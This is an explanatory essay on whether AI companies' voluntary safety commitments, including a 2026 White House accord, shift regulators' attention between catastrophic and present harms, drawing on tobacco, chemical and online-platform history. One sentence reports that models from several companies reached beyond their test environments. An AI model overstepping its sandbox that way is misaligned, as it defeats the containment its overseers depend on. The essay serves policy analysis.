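# How to Tell Whether AI Companies' Safety Commitments Steer Regulators Toward Some Risks and Away From Others

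## What agenda-steering means and which pledges are in question

Companies that build advanced AI lobby the governments that write AI law. They also make voluntary commitments about safety, which are public promises about their own conduct that no law compels them to make or keep. Suppose that while a legislature is considering whether employers may let software fire people, a company pledges to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The pledge may be sincere and useful, but it may also leave legislators with the impression that weapons are the AI problem worth their time and that automated firing can wait.

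Critics who suspect that second effect disagree about its direction. Some believe that companies dwell on catastrophic risks (possible harms on a mass scale, such as AI-aided weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of human control over AI). This, they believe, draws attention away from present harms (those AI already causes, such as discrimination, fraud, loss of privacy and damage to children). Others believe that companies will happily discuss modest fixes for today's products if that keeps binding limits off their most powerful models.

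Events in September 2026 came close to the imagined case. On September 29, President Donald Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to monitor their models for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. The next day, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a law that bars employers from leaving discipline and firing to AI alone. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that he had already signed laws that month on children's chatbots and on the energy and water use of data centers, and that Republican senators in Washington blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. The timing proves very little, because California's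 legislature had passed its bills before anyone drafted the accord, and signing the accord is no evidence that a company opposed any of them. A stronger claim would have to specify the kind of influence involved.

### Agendas, frames and steering

An agenda is the set of problems that a regulator or legislature is actively working on, and their order of priority. In 1972, the political scientists Roger Cobb and Charles Elder distinguished the problems that the public thinks government should deal with from the few that officials have taken up. Data centers had drawn opposition in communities across the United States by September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), so they are on the public's list whether or not any given legislature has taken them up. A problem can also reach the official agenda and stay near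 the bottom of it. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026 but none had reached the House floor as of mid-September.

Agenda-setting means getting a problem onto that official list, or higher up it. Campaigners, journalists and scientists all do it, and it is not improper. Agenda-steering is narrower, covering only conduct by a company that raises some risks and lowers others on a regulator's agenda, to the company's advantage. The definition leaves out motive because a company can steer without meaning to, and intent needs separate evidence.

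Much steering would have to work through frames. Robert Entman gave the standard definition in a 1993 article: framing is selecting some aspects of reality and making them more salient, so as to promote a particular definition of the problem, a cause, a moral judgment and a remedy. His example was the Cold War frame in American news. Reporters who used it presented certain foreign civil wars as problems, communist rebels as the cause, and American support for the other side as the remedy. Speakers can likewise frame the same risk, such as an AI-aided cyberattack, in different ways. Blaming a criminal who misused a model makes better screening of users look like the answer, while blaming a company that released the model too early makes a regulator with power to stop releases look like the answer. When a company makes a safety pledge, the remedy it offers is always its own controls.

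### Where the idea comes from

In *The Semisovereign People* (1960), E. E. Schattschneider compared politics to a street fight whose result depends on whether the crowd joins in. The stronger fighter wants the crowd to stay out, and the weaker one has reason to call for help. Schattschneider called the extent of the crowd's involvement the scope of conflict. He also argued that people cannot fight over everything at once, so each conflict that takes hold displaces others, and he considered substituting one conflict for another the most devastating strategy in politics. "Some issues are organized into politics while others are organized out," he wrote. Both ideas apply to AI pledges. If six companies and a president settle among themselves a matter that would otherwise go to a congressional fight involving unions, parents and state governments, they narrow the scope. Replacing a dispute about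 firing workers with one about weapons is displacement, the part of his argument that corresponds to steering.

*Two Faces of Power*, a 1962 article by Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, argues that a powerful group may never need to win a vote, because it can confine public debate to questions that are harmless to it. Bachrach and Baratz were objecting to the approach of political scientists such as Robert Dahl, who measured power by seeing who won contested decisions. They imagined a professor who resolves to attack a university policy at the faculty meeting, then sits silent for fear that colleagues will think him disloyal. The minutes of that meeting would show no conflict. They proposed starting with the values and procedures that favor some issues over others in an institution, then asking who gains from that bias and who loses.

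Nobody can observe a debate that did not happen, as critics forcefully pointed out. Matthew Crenson partly addressed this problem in *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971) by comparing two neighboring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago acted against air pollution in 1949. Gary, where U.S. Steel was dominant, waited until 1962, and Crenson found that the company had hardly needed to lobby because local politicians anticipated its reaction. The towns differed in more than their employers, so the comparison is suggestive at best. But it does show that a claim about a missing decision needs evidence from a similar place where the decision was made.

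*Cultural Strategies of Agenda Denial* (1997), by Roger Cobb and Marc Howard Ross, describes how opponents keep a problem from getting official attention. The easiest tactic is to ignore the problem or deny that it exists. If that fails, opponents attack the people raising it, or placate them with symbolic steps such as a new committee or a token concession. Threats and economic pressure come last because they take the most effort. A voluntary commitment can be either symbolic placation or a real concession, and the two look alike when first announced.

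### What steering is not

Critics often confuse steering with similar charges against companies, the simplest of which is breaking a promise. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the accord's six signatories have agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026. A signatory with no auditor in January 2027 will have broken its promise, but regulators' priorities may be unchanged. Conversely, a company that fully keeps its pledge may be more persuasive to regulators about which risks matter.

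Open lobbying is a direct request to officials about a rule. For example, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, reportedly called Trump about a proposed AI regulator (Constantin, 2026, *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*). The call may have been private, but it was about a specific proposal already under consideration, whereas steering affects which proposals get considered.

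Ethics-washing means using ethical language or advisory bodies to improve a company's reputation without changing its practices. Critics accused Google of this in 2019, when it announced an outside council on AI ethics and dissolved it about a week later. Ethics-washing need not emphasize one risk over another, and it is as likely to be aimed at customers and employees as at legislators.

Regulatory capture is an outcome in which rules or regulators serve the regulated industry at the public's expense. In 2024, a group of senators led by Chuck Schumer published a roadmap for AI policy after a year of forums with experts. Some of those experts complained that it was "bending over backwards to accommodate the industry's interests", as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #36* quotes from *Fast Company*. That is an accusation of capture, which one could test by reading the roadmap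 and asking whom it serves. Steering is one possible route to capture, as are campaign donations and jobs for former officials.

Forestalling, which means using a voluntary measure to make a binding law seem unnecessary, is harder to separate from steering. One of the bills that Saxena described would require outside audits of companies that develop advanced AI, and the accord's signatories also promised outside audits. If legislators conclude that the promise makes the bill redundant, the companies have forestalled a law on the danger they pledged to guard against. That danger may then move down the agenda because officials can treat it as dealt with, whereas people who accuse companies of talking up catastrophe expect it to move up. A claim of steering therefore has to state whether a risk is being moved up or down the agenda.

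### The pledges, 2023 to 2026

On July 21, 2023, the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments it had sought from Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* lists eight items under safety, security and trust, on subjects from weapons to bias and privacy. Items about particular models cover only those more powerful than the company's best model at the time. The companies intended the commitments to be temporary, lasting "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", but Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* left open whether they would become a basis for regulation or an obstacle to it. Five days after the announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety practices.

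Companies next published safety frameworks, their own policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do if they find them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. No government convened the companies to produce these frameworks the way the White House did for the earlier commitments, but the Center for AI Safety noted that persuading companies to adopt such policies had been a key goal of some AI safety advocates.

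Later in May 2024, the governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies agreed to assess risks throughout a system's life and to set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable. They also accepted that they might have to halt development or deployment if they could not keep a risk below its threshold. The center saw this as equivalent to Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, so the governments were asking the whole industry for what Anthropic had put in writing eight months earlier. The center judged such pledges insufficient because companies can break them without serious repercussions. A reader of its newsletter replied that breaking one has real consequences, including liability for misleading customers or shareholders, and that in many industries self-governance has been the first step toward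 law.

The most recent pledge is the accord of September 2026. Trump hosted the lunch at the White House, but Zuckerberg conceived the accord and circulated the draft, according to Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, and to Politico reporters, who confirmed the story with five people familiar with the meeting. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, reports that two of those people said Nvidia's Jensen Huang and administration officials helped shape the text. The sources are anonymous, and Meta declined to comment to Politico. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended, but neither company signed.

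The accord calls for four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. It set no penalties and, at first, no deadlines. In December the companies agreed to have the internal team and the auditor in place by the end of the year and minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027. The accord refers loosely to future laws or regulations, and its supporters read it differently. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, took this to mean that Sacks considered the job done.

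Who asked for a pledge matters, because a government that chooses the topics is partly responsible for the emphasis. Before the White House gathered its commitments in 2023, senior American officials had voiced concern about AI-planned cyberattacks, and two senators had proposed a bill on AI and bioweapons. The companies' attention to those risks may therefore have followed the official agenda instead of leading it. The accord is easier to attribute to a company, if reports about its drafting are right. Still, its language on models that hack into outside systems came after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents in which their models reached beyond test environments.

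### What a finding of steering must show

To show that a company has steered a regulator, a critic has to show that the company emphasized risks selectively, that it benefited, and that the regulator's agenda moved. Emphasis is selective when a company gives some risks more weight, and others less, than an independent ranking, called a baseline, would justify. Without a baseline, a critic who complains that a pledge neglects discrimination shows only that the company's priorities differ from the critic's own.

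Advantage means that the company is better off if officials work on the risks it stresses than on those it passes over. For example, it might already run the tests that a law on weapons risk would require, but face lawsuits under a law on biased hiring software. A company can also gain when a bill combines subjects. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September 2026 on a draft that would let Washington block unsafe models and would also override state AI laws. Federal preemption means that a national law or order overrides state laws on the same subject. A company could benefit from such a bill, even one focused on catastrophic risk, if it expected little trouble from the power to block models and much more from laws like California's.

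Accusers most often skip movement, which requires that the regulator's priorities changed in the direction of the company's emphasis and that the company's conduct contributed to the change. It is doubtful that the accord meets this requirement. On the day of the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*), and ten days earlier Trump had promised not to hinder the industry's growth in any way. Officials who already held that view did not need a pledge to persuade them. Congress, which had bills pending, is a more plausible place to look for movement. Without movement, emphasis and advantage would amount to an attempt at steering, or only to a company talking about the risks it knows best.

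An investigator testing a claim of this kind can start with tobacco, chemicals and online platforms, where the record is older and fuller, to learn what signs steering leaves. The next step is to state the suspicion in a form that evidence could refute, naming the company, the risks, the regulator and the dates. The investigator then sets a baseline, preferably before reading any pledges, and codes the commitment texts by assigning each passage to a risk and counting. After that, the investigator checks lobbying records to see whether the company told legislators the same things it told the public, and then its later conduct to see whether it acted on the risks it had stressed. Measuring whether and when regulators' attention moved is worthwhile only after these checks. The last step is to weigh steering against innocent explanations, such as a company's expertise or a government's request.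 The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a suitable case for trying all these steps together.

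## What tobacco, chemicals and online platforms show about steering

Tobacco companies, chemical companies and online platforms all made voluntary commitments while governments were weighing laws. In several cases, later evidence shows which issue the companies raised and which they held back. The record is fullest for tobacco, because lawsuits forced cigarette companies to make their files public, including what executives wrote to one another about their public promises. It is thinner for chemical companies and online platforms.

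### Tobacco

In December 1953, the heads of the main American cigarette companies met a public relations firm, Hill & Knowlton, in New York. New studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and one had shown that tobacco tar caused skin cancer in mice. The companies replied on January 4, 1954, with a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, in which they also founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee (TIRC). TIRC's *A Frank Statement To Cigarette Smokers* (1954) called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business" and promised to support research "into all phases of tobacco use and health". It also promised that a scientist of national repute would run the research, advised by a board of scientists with no stake in the industry.

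The pledge drew attention to what causes lung cancer, which the companies described as a wide-open question, and away from what to do about cigarettes, since there seemed little point in acting before the research was finished. Some executives may have believed this. An industry lawyer later recalled that many of them expected the claims about cancer to prove false. But in 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R. J. Reynolds, had reviewed 78 scientific papers for the company and concluded that the clinical studies tended to confirm the link.

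The committee's later work fits the less charitable reading. Clarence Cook Little, the first chairman of its scientific board, testified in a 1960 court case that the committee had carried out no studies of tobacco smoke. When researchers surveyed scientists funded by its successor in 1989, only one in six said their project had anything to do with understanding smoking and health. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* (Gilmore, Barry and Fabbri, 2025) calls such work "distracting" science. It looked into other causes of cancer and heart disease and could be technically sound, so peer reviewers had no reason to reject it. In a 1972 memo, Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobby group, wrote that the strategy for nearly twenty years had included "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it".

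On January 11, 1964, an advisory committee to the US surgeon general concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. A week later the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, announced that it intended to require health warnings on cigarette packs and in advertisements. It held hearings in March. *Cigarette Ads Are Banned from Broadcast Media* (Sherman, 2021) reports that the industry announced a voluntary advertising code within a month of the hearings. Nine manufacturers agreed not to use athletes' testimonials or models who were or looked younger than 25, and not to advertise in college newspapers. An independent administrator could fine them up to $100,000. Time magazine called the code "a clear attempt to forestall, or at least to soften" the FTC's controls, but also reported that the companies had begun discussing a code before the surgeon general's report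 came out.

The code was mostly about young people and glamour, whereas the FTC wanted to tell smokers of every age that cigarettes could kill them. Klebe (1979) reports in *Actions of the Congress and the Federal Government on Smoking and Health* that the FTC issued its rule on June 23, 1964, and that a House committee opened hearings the same day. The committee asked the FTC to hold off while Congress studied the subject, and the FTC agreed. In July 1965 Congress passed a law that required a warning on packs but not in advertisements, and it barred the FTC for four years from requiring one there.

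The companies therefore got much of what they wanted, but it is unclear how much the code contributed. Members from tobacco states were powerful in Congress, and the industry also lobbied openly for the outcome. According to EBSCO's *Federal Law Requires Cigarette Warning Labels*, the industry's lobbyist Earle Clements, a former senator, urged the companies to ask Congress for a labeling law so that the FTC would not control the issue.

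The evidence that the companies broke the code is better. *Decision and Aftermath*, a master's thesis (Pontius, 1966), concluded that the code had not changed the main thrust of cigarette advertising. Three decades later, *The tobacco industry's code of advertising in the United States* (Richards, Tye and Fischer) found that companies had regularly violated the code's main provisions and had quietly dismantled its enforcement soon after adopting it. All that time, the companies cited the code to legislators as a reason not to regulate.

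#### Programs against underage smoking

From the 1980s on, cigarette companies paid for campaigns to keep children from smoking. They trained shop assistants to ask for proof of age and urged parents to talk to their children. These campaigns drew attention away from the companies' own marketing and toward the sale of cigarettes to minors, a problem that shopkeepers and parents could be expected to solve.

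A 2002 article by Anne Landman, Pamela Ling and Stanton Glantz, based on company files, describes the purpose of the tobacco industry's youth programs. It quotes a 1991 Philip Morris memo warning that the industry would soon face severe marketing restrictions if it did not quickly show some responsibility on youth access. *Harmful Marketing* describes an industry campaign, supposedly for parents, that ran in states considering limits on marketing to young people and served to reassure politicians that they need not act. Some of the wording in the files that comes closest to an admission of steering concerns the World Health Organization (WHO) tobacco treaty. When work on the treaty began, companies saw youth programs as a way to "make a significant gesture that would divert attention" from it, a phrase that Savell, Gilmore and Fooks (2014) quote from research on industry files in *How Does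 the Tobacco Industry Attempt to Influence Marketing Regulations?*

Philip Morris planned to use a youth program to help defeat a Vermont bill on a different subject. The bill, introduced in February 1997, would have made cigarette companies disclose their additives. *Hiding in the Shadows* (Velicer and Glantz, 2015) describes the plan. The company expected bad publicity from the debate and intended to offset it by becoming "hyper-aggressive" in running Action Against Access, its program on sales to minors. It also wanted local businesses to worry that the makers of ice cream and pancake syrup would have to reveal their recipes next. Schattschneider expected the weaker side in a conflict to try to involve more people. Philip Morris was very large, but it did this because it was losing the argument over disclosure itself: in a national poll it commissioned, about three-quarters of both smokers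 and non-smokers favored disclosure. The bill died in committee, apparently before the company had carried out the whole plan, so the document is good evidence of what the company intended but doesn't show whether the tactic works.

Gilmore and colleagues report that the programs either had no effect on youth smoking or increased it. One of the studies they drew on, by Melanie Wakefield and colleagues (2006), found that older teenagers with more exposure to the companies' advertisements aimed at parents were somewhat more likely to have smoked in the past month.

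#### Philip Morris asks for regulation

In 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no authority over tobacco. Philip Morris, which had fought the agency in that case, then began to call for a law granting that authority. In a 2005 article based on the company's files, Patricia McDaniel and Ruth Malone found that it hoped to look legitimate and responsible and to improve its position in lawsuits. The law Congress passed in 2009 let the FDA set product standards and restrict marketing, but not ban cigarettes or reduce their nicotine to zero. Rival manufacturers called it the Marlboro Monopoly Act, because limits on advertising make it harder for rivals to catch up with the market leader.

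On this evidence Philip Morris had something to gain, and the law focused officials on how cigarettes are made and sold without letting them decide whether companies should sell them at all. But the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids and other health groups also supported the law, and they had wanted FDA regulation for longer than Philip Morris had. The agency has since used its powers in ways that no cigarette company would choose, proposing in January 2025 a limit on nicotine low enough to make cigarettes minimally addictive or nonaddictive. A company's support for a law is therefore weak evidence of steering, even when its private reasons are selfish.

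The FDA commissioned *Clearing the Smoke*, an expert report on products that might reduce the harm from tobacco. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report Clearing the Smoke* documents extensive coordination among company scientists, lawyers and executives over what to tell the experts. It also acknowledges that the written record cannot show that the information they presented led to any particular outcome.

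#### How common the tactics were

Single cases may be unusual, so Savell and colleagues searched for every study in English, covering 1990 to 2013, of how tobacco companies tried to influence marketing rules. Of 1,754 articles, 48 met their criteria, one of which was that verifiable evidence support each claim. The researchers sorted the companies' tactics into six strategies and tallied how often each strategy appeared, counting a tactic only once per policy.

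| Strategy | What companies did | Times found |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Lobbied officials directly or through others; commissioned research | 44 |
| Constituency building | Formed alliances with other industries, unions and members of the public | 42 |
| Policy substitution | Offered a voluntary code, a weaker law or an education program | 32 |
| Legal | Sued, threatened to sue, or sought laws that override stricter ones | 15 |
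| Constituency fragmentation and destabilization | Weakened or discredited opponents | 2 |
| Financial incentive | Offered gifts or jobs | 2 |

Voluntary commitments fall under policy substitution. Companies promoted a voluntary code in 18 of those 32 instances, a different law in eight, and an education program or something similar in six. When Malaysia considered a ban on tobacco advertising, for example, the industry wrote its own marketing code. When Australian officials proposed new health warnings in 1991, companies backed the smaller European ones, which appeared at the bottom of the pack. The review also sorts the companies' arguments into four frames. Companies warned of unintended consequences 32 times, said that a rule would be illegal 30 times, called it unnecessary 13 times, and said it lacked evidence 11 times.

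Savell and colleagues describe their counts as only a rough guide. They found two instances each of bribery and attacks on opponents, but both were probably more common than that. More importantly for a claim of steering, many of the articles they reviewed did not record whether the proposed rule passed, so the review cannot show which tactics worked.

Heikki Hiilamo and Stanton Glantz compared health warnings on cigarette packs across countries. Their findings are summarized in *Healthy people and healthy profits?* (Buse, Tanaka and Hawkes, 2017). Countries that had avoided voluntary agreements with the industry in the early 1990s were more likely to adopt the strong warnings that the WHO treaty later called for. The agreements may have reduced the pressure on legislators to act, but the governments that signed them may already have been reluctant to regulate. The comparison cannot fully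 separate these explanations.

Article 5.3 of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control requires governments to protect their health policies from the tobacco industry's interests. Guidelines adopted in 2008 recommend that governments reject partnerships and unenforceable agreements with tobacco companies, including any voluntary code that the industry drafted and offers as a substitute for enforceable law.

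Few governments follow the guidelines fully. In *Controlling corporate influence in health policy making?*, Fooks, Smith and colleagues (2017) checked 155 countries against 24 of the detailed recommendations and found that the countries had implemented 16 percent of them. Measures adopted because of the treaty usually covered only the health ministry, which left companies free to approach the ministries of trade or finance. The 16 percent figure may be somewhat low, because the researchers relied on documents and could have missed unwritten practice.

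### Chemicals

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The Canadian chemical industry launched a program called Responsible Care the following year, and the main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted it in 1988 as a condition of membership. Companies pledged to follow codes on emergency planning, process safety, pollution, transport, workers' health and product handling. They graded their own progress, and for more than a decade the association did not require outside audits.

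Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the program in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They took the toxic releases that American factories must report to the federal government, weighted them by toxicity, and compared each factory with what would be expected for its size and line of business. They followed about 3,600 factories belonging to some 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, and about 130 of the firms were in the program. Companies that joined tended to be dirtier than average for their line of business, and after joining they improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox suggested that, without penalties, poor performers could join for the reputation and leave the work to others. Buse and colleagues describe a similar result for food companies in Canada. Companies that had pledged to promote healthier choices to children advertised foods with more fat, sugar and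 sodium than companies that had not.

Companies with bigger problems may be both more likely to join and slower to improve. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this in 2013 by comparing plants that were alike except for membership. They still found that members' plants released 15.9 percent more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than non-members' plants. In a companion study of accidents, however, members' plants had about three fewer accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69 percent.

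Bhopal had made the public afraid of accidents, and an explosion is far easier to notice than a slow release of solvent. The companies may have put their effort where neighbors and reporters would see it. If so, they emphasized some risks over others in what they did as well as in what they said, though the studies cover different years and neither tested for a motive.

It is much less clear that Responsible Care influenced regulators. Congress required companies to report toxic releases in 1986, after the Bhopal disaster, and tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, two years after the American program began. Using industry documents, Michael Givel (2007) concluded that the program was meant chiefly to improve the public's opinion of the industry while companies went on opposing stronger laws. This was more an attempt to forestall regulation than to steer it, and it largely failed in those years.

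#### From the cigarette to the sofa

The history of flame retardants is a better example of one problem displacing another. A cigarette left on a sofa can smolder for a long time before the sofa catches fire, and for decades this was the leading cause of death in American house fires. Legislators could make manufacturers change either the cigarette or the sofa. In 1979 Representative Joe Moakley of Massachusetts introduced a bill to require cigarettes that go out when nobody is smoking them. Cigarette companies said such cigarettes were impractical and that smokers would not like them.

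The Tobacco Institute then courted the fire service by giving fire departments money for safety education, a voluntary program that any fire chief would welcome. Peter Sparber, a former vice president of the institute, helped organize a national association of state fire marshals and advised it on legislation while the institute was paying him. In the early 1990s the marshals asked the federal government to set flammability rules for furniture. Patricia Callahan and Sam Roe reported this in the *Chicago Tribune* series *Playing with Fire* (2012), using the tobacco archive. The marshals had their own reasons to worry about furniture, since burning foam gives off intense heat and toxic smoke. But the effect was to shift attention from cigarettes to furniture.

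Makers of flame retardants benefited as well, because California had required since 1975 that furniture foam withstand a small flame for 12 seconds, and the cheapest way to comply was to add their chemicals. When legislators later tried to relax the rule because of evidence that the chemicals were building up in people's bodies, a group called Citizens for Fire Safety, funded by the three largest manufacturers, opposed the change. Its star witness, a burn surgeon, told legislators about babies who had died on untreated cushions, but the *Tribune* found that these babies did not exist.

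Later events suggest that cigarettes were the better target. New York required self-extinguishing cigarettes in 2004, and by 2011 every state had done so. Michelle Yau and Stephen Marshall (2014) linked these laws to a drop of about a fifth in deaths from house fires. In 2013 California replaced its flame test with a fabric smolder test that manufacturers can pass without flame retardants.

This case comes closest to meeting all three requirements for a finding of steering. The tobacco companies stressed one cause of fires over another, they benefited from doing so, and officials focused on the cause the companies preferred. Even so, we cannot tell from the files how soon legislators would have acted on cigarettes if the institute had left the fire marshals alone.

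### Online platforms

#### The European codes

In May 2016, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed with the European Commission on a code of conduct on illegal hate speech. They promised to review most valid complaints within 24 hours and to remove illegal posts. The Commission then had organizations across Europe send test complaints. In the first round, at the end of 2016, the companies removed 28 percent of the reported posts. The share reached 71 percent in 2020 and fell to about 64 percent in 2022.

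Discussion focused on the speed and rate of removal because the Commission measured them. The code barely addressed how the platforms' own ranking systems spread hateful posts, or users whose lawful posts were removed by mistake. Two digital rights groups, European Digital Rights and Access Now, walked out of the Commission's wider talks with the companies in protest at being shut out of the drafting. The Commission shared responsibility for the emphasis on removal. After terrorist attacks and a surge of abuse against refugees, it wanted posts taken down quickly, and the companies agreed to do so.

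The code did not prevent a law either. German officials made a similar arrangement with the platforms in 2015 and had the results tested. In early 2017 they learned that YouTube had deleted 90 percent of the criminal posts that ordinary users reported, while Facebook had deleted 39 percent and Twitter 1 percent. That June, parliament passed a law with fines of up to 50 million euros. In this instance, published measurements of how well companies kept a voluntary commitment gave lawmakers grounds to regulate.

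The code on disinformation gives more reason to suspect steering. Early in 2018, an expert group that included representatives of Facebook and Google was advising the Commission on false news. Monique Goyens, the head of a European consumer federation, was also a member. She told the journalists' network Investigate Europe that she and others had wanted the Commission to examine whether the platforms' market power and advertising business helped disinformation spread. She said that the platforms' representatives pressed other members hard and that the proposal failed.

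That autumn, Facebook, Google and Twitter signed a voluntary code in which they promised to cut off advertising money to those who spread disinformation, label political advertisements and close fake accounts. A panel of media, academic and civil society representatives complained that the code contained "no common approach, no clear and meaningful commitments". If Goyens is right, the companies directed attention toward bad actors who abuse their services and away from how those services make money. This is one participant's account, and she had a stake in the dispute, but it concerns a specific proposal at a specific time, and other members of the group could confirm or deny it.

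The Commission was soon dissatisfied and asked for a stronger code. In June 2022, 34 signatories agreed to one with 44 commitments and 128 specific measures. By then the European Union had settled on the Digital Services Act, a law that makes large platforms assess the risks their services create, and the Commission planned to use the code in enforcing it. Twitter left the code in 2023, and Google said in January 2025 that it would not add fact-checks to its search results. The voluntary code lasted about four years before officials tied it to a law. Those four years could be a delay that the companies won, or the time that a complicated law usually takes.

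#### Facebook asks for new rules

On March 30, 2019, Mark Zuckerberg wrote in the *Washington Post* that the internet needed new rules in four areas: harmful content, elections, privacy, and the freedom to move one's data between services. Facebook later advertised widely that it supported updated internet regulations. Facebook already did some of what Zuckerberg proposed. For instance, he wanted every major service to publish regular reports on how well it removed harmful content, which he said Facebook was doing.

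In private, Facebook had asked officials for different things. Four weeks before the article appeared, *The Observer* reported on internal documents from a California lawsuit. They described Facebook's worldwide lobbying against privacy laws, including the European data protection law that Zuckerberg was about to praise as a model. The company spent nearly $17 million on federal lobbying in 2019 and nearly $20 million in 2020. It also helped fund the American Edge Project, which argued against breaking up or tightly regulating American technology companies. The article's four areas did not include market power or the design of Facebook's ranking system.

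In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, gave thousands of internal pages to the *Wall Street Journal* and to Congress. They showed that staff had studied some of the subjects missing from the campaign. According to a 2019 presentation, Instagram, which Facebook owns, made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. Other documents described employees' warnings that a 2018 change to how posts were ranked was rewarding outrage. Facebook replied that the figure on girls referred only to those who already had such problems, and that most teenagers in the same research found Instagram helpful or neutral on most issues. That is a fair point about the size of the harm, but it does not explain why a company calling for regulation left out risks that its own researchers had raised.

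The omissions were selective, and the company had a lot to lose from rules on ranking or competition. But there is little sign the campaign worked. Congress enacted none of the rules Zuckerberg proposed, federal officials sued to break up the company in December 2020, and Haugen's testimony put teenagers at the center of the debate.

### Signs that recur

Companies often make a commitment just before officials act. The cigarette makers announced their advertising code weeks after the FTC's hearings. *Part of the Solution* (Lacy-Nichols and Williams, 2021) gives examples from the food industry. A group of large companies launched a global pledge during the 2008 meeting where health ministers were to discuss marketing to children, and soft drink makers have promised to cut sugar when governments began to consider taxes or labels. Timing alone is weak evidence, because the same public worry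 can prompt a company and a legislature to act in the same month. It is stronger evidence when the pledge and the proposed law cover different subjects, as they did in 1964.

Another sign is that responsibility shifts from the company to its users or to others who handle the product. Gilmore and colleagues describe a 1972 agreement between the British government and the tobacco industry under which packs carried "health hints", such as advice to leave a long stub. The youth programs made shopkeepers and parents responsible, and the first disinformation code was largely about people who abuse a platform. Users are often partly to blame, but an investigator can check whether the company's account of the problem mentions any of its own decisions.

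The remedy also tends to be something the company already does or sells. Facebook recommended its own reports, and the makers of flame retardants recommended flame retardants. *The Limits of Corporate Social Responsibility* (Fooks, Gilmore and colleagues, 2012) lists ventilation among the measures that British American Tobacco promoted in place of bans on smoking indoors. Ventilation let customers keep smoking, and no research showed that it protected anyone's health. A company may honestly recommend what it knows how to do, so this sign is strongest when the company opposed an available remedy that was cheaper or better, as with the self-extinguishing cigarette.

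None of these signs proves that a company is steering regulators. Researchers found them by studying industries already notorious for misleading the public, and nobody has counted how often they accompany honest pledges. Anyone going by the signs alone would have been suspicious of Britain's voluntary salt reduction program, which food companies took part in while the government was pressing them to act. Yet Buse and colleagues report that average salt consumption fell from 9.5 grams a day in 2001 to 8.1 in 2011, helped by public campaigns and better labels. That was a real improvement, though still short of the official goal of 6 grams.

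The tobacco companies' internal documents proved what others had suspected. *Time* had guessed the purpose of the advertising code within days, but the first research based on internal documents did not appear until 1995. A settlement with the state of Minnesota and a national settlement with most other states, both in 1998, and a federal racketeering judgment in 2006 then required the companies to make public the files they had handed over in court. According to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?*, the national settlement also dissolved the research body that the companies had founded in 1954, by then called the Council for Tobacco Research. Much of the record on chemicals and some of the record on Facebook also came from lawsuits, and the rest of the Facebook record came from Haugen. These files are most useful for showing what companies intended. To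 find out whether officials changed course as a result, researchers have had to look at votes, dates and comparisons between places.

### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Cigarette companies played down the danger of their product. Savell and colleagues found no case in which the companies used the dangers of smoking to support their arguments, and one case, in Uzbekistan in 1994, in which they still denied those dangers. Several heads of AI companies have said publicly that their technology could cause a catastrophe, so critics who accuse them of overstating that danger are describing nearly the opposite of what the tobacco industry did. Philip Morris's support for the FDA and Facebook's call for new rules are closer parallels, but the evidence doesn't show that either company drew officials away from a more important problem.

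Hindsight also makes it easier to see which concerns tobacco companies pushed aside. By 1964 scientists could estimate how much smoking raised death rates, so a code about the age of models in advertisements clearly mattered less than the harm from smoking itself. No one can make a comparable estimate for an AI-aided pandemic or for loss of human control over AI. A company that stresses those risks over discrimination may be distracting officials, or it may be right that they are worse.

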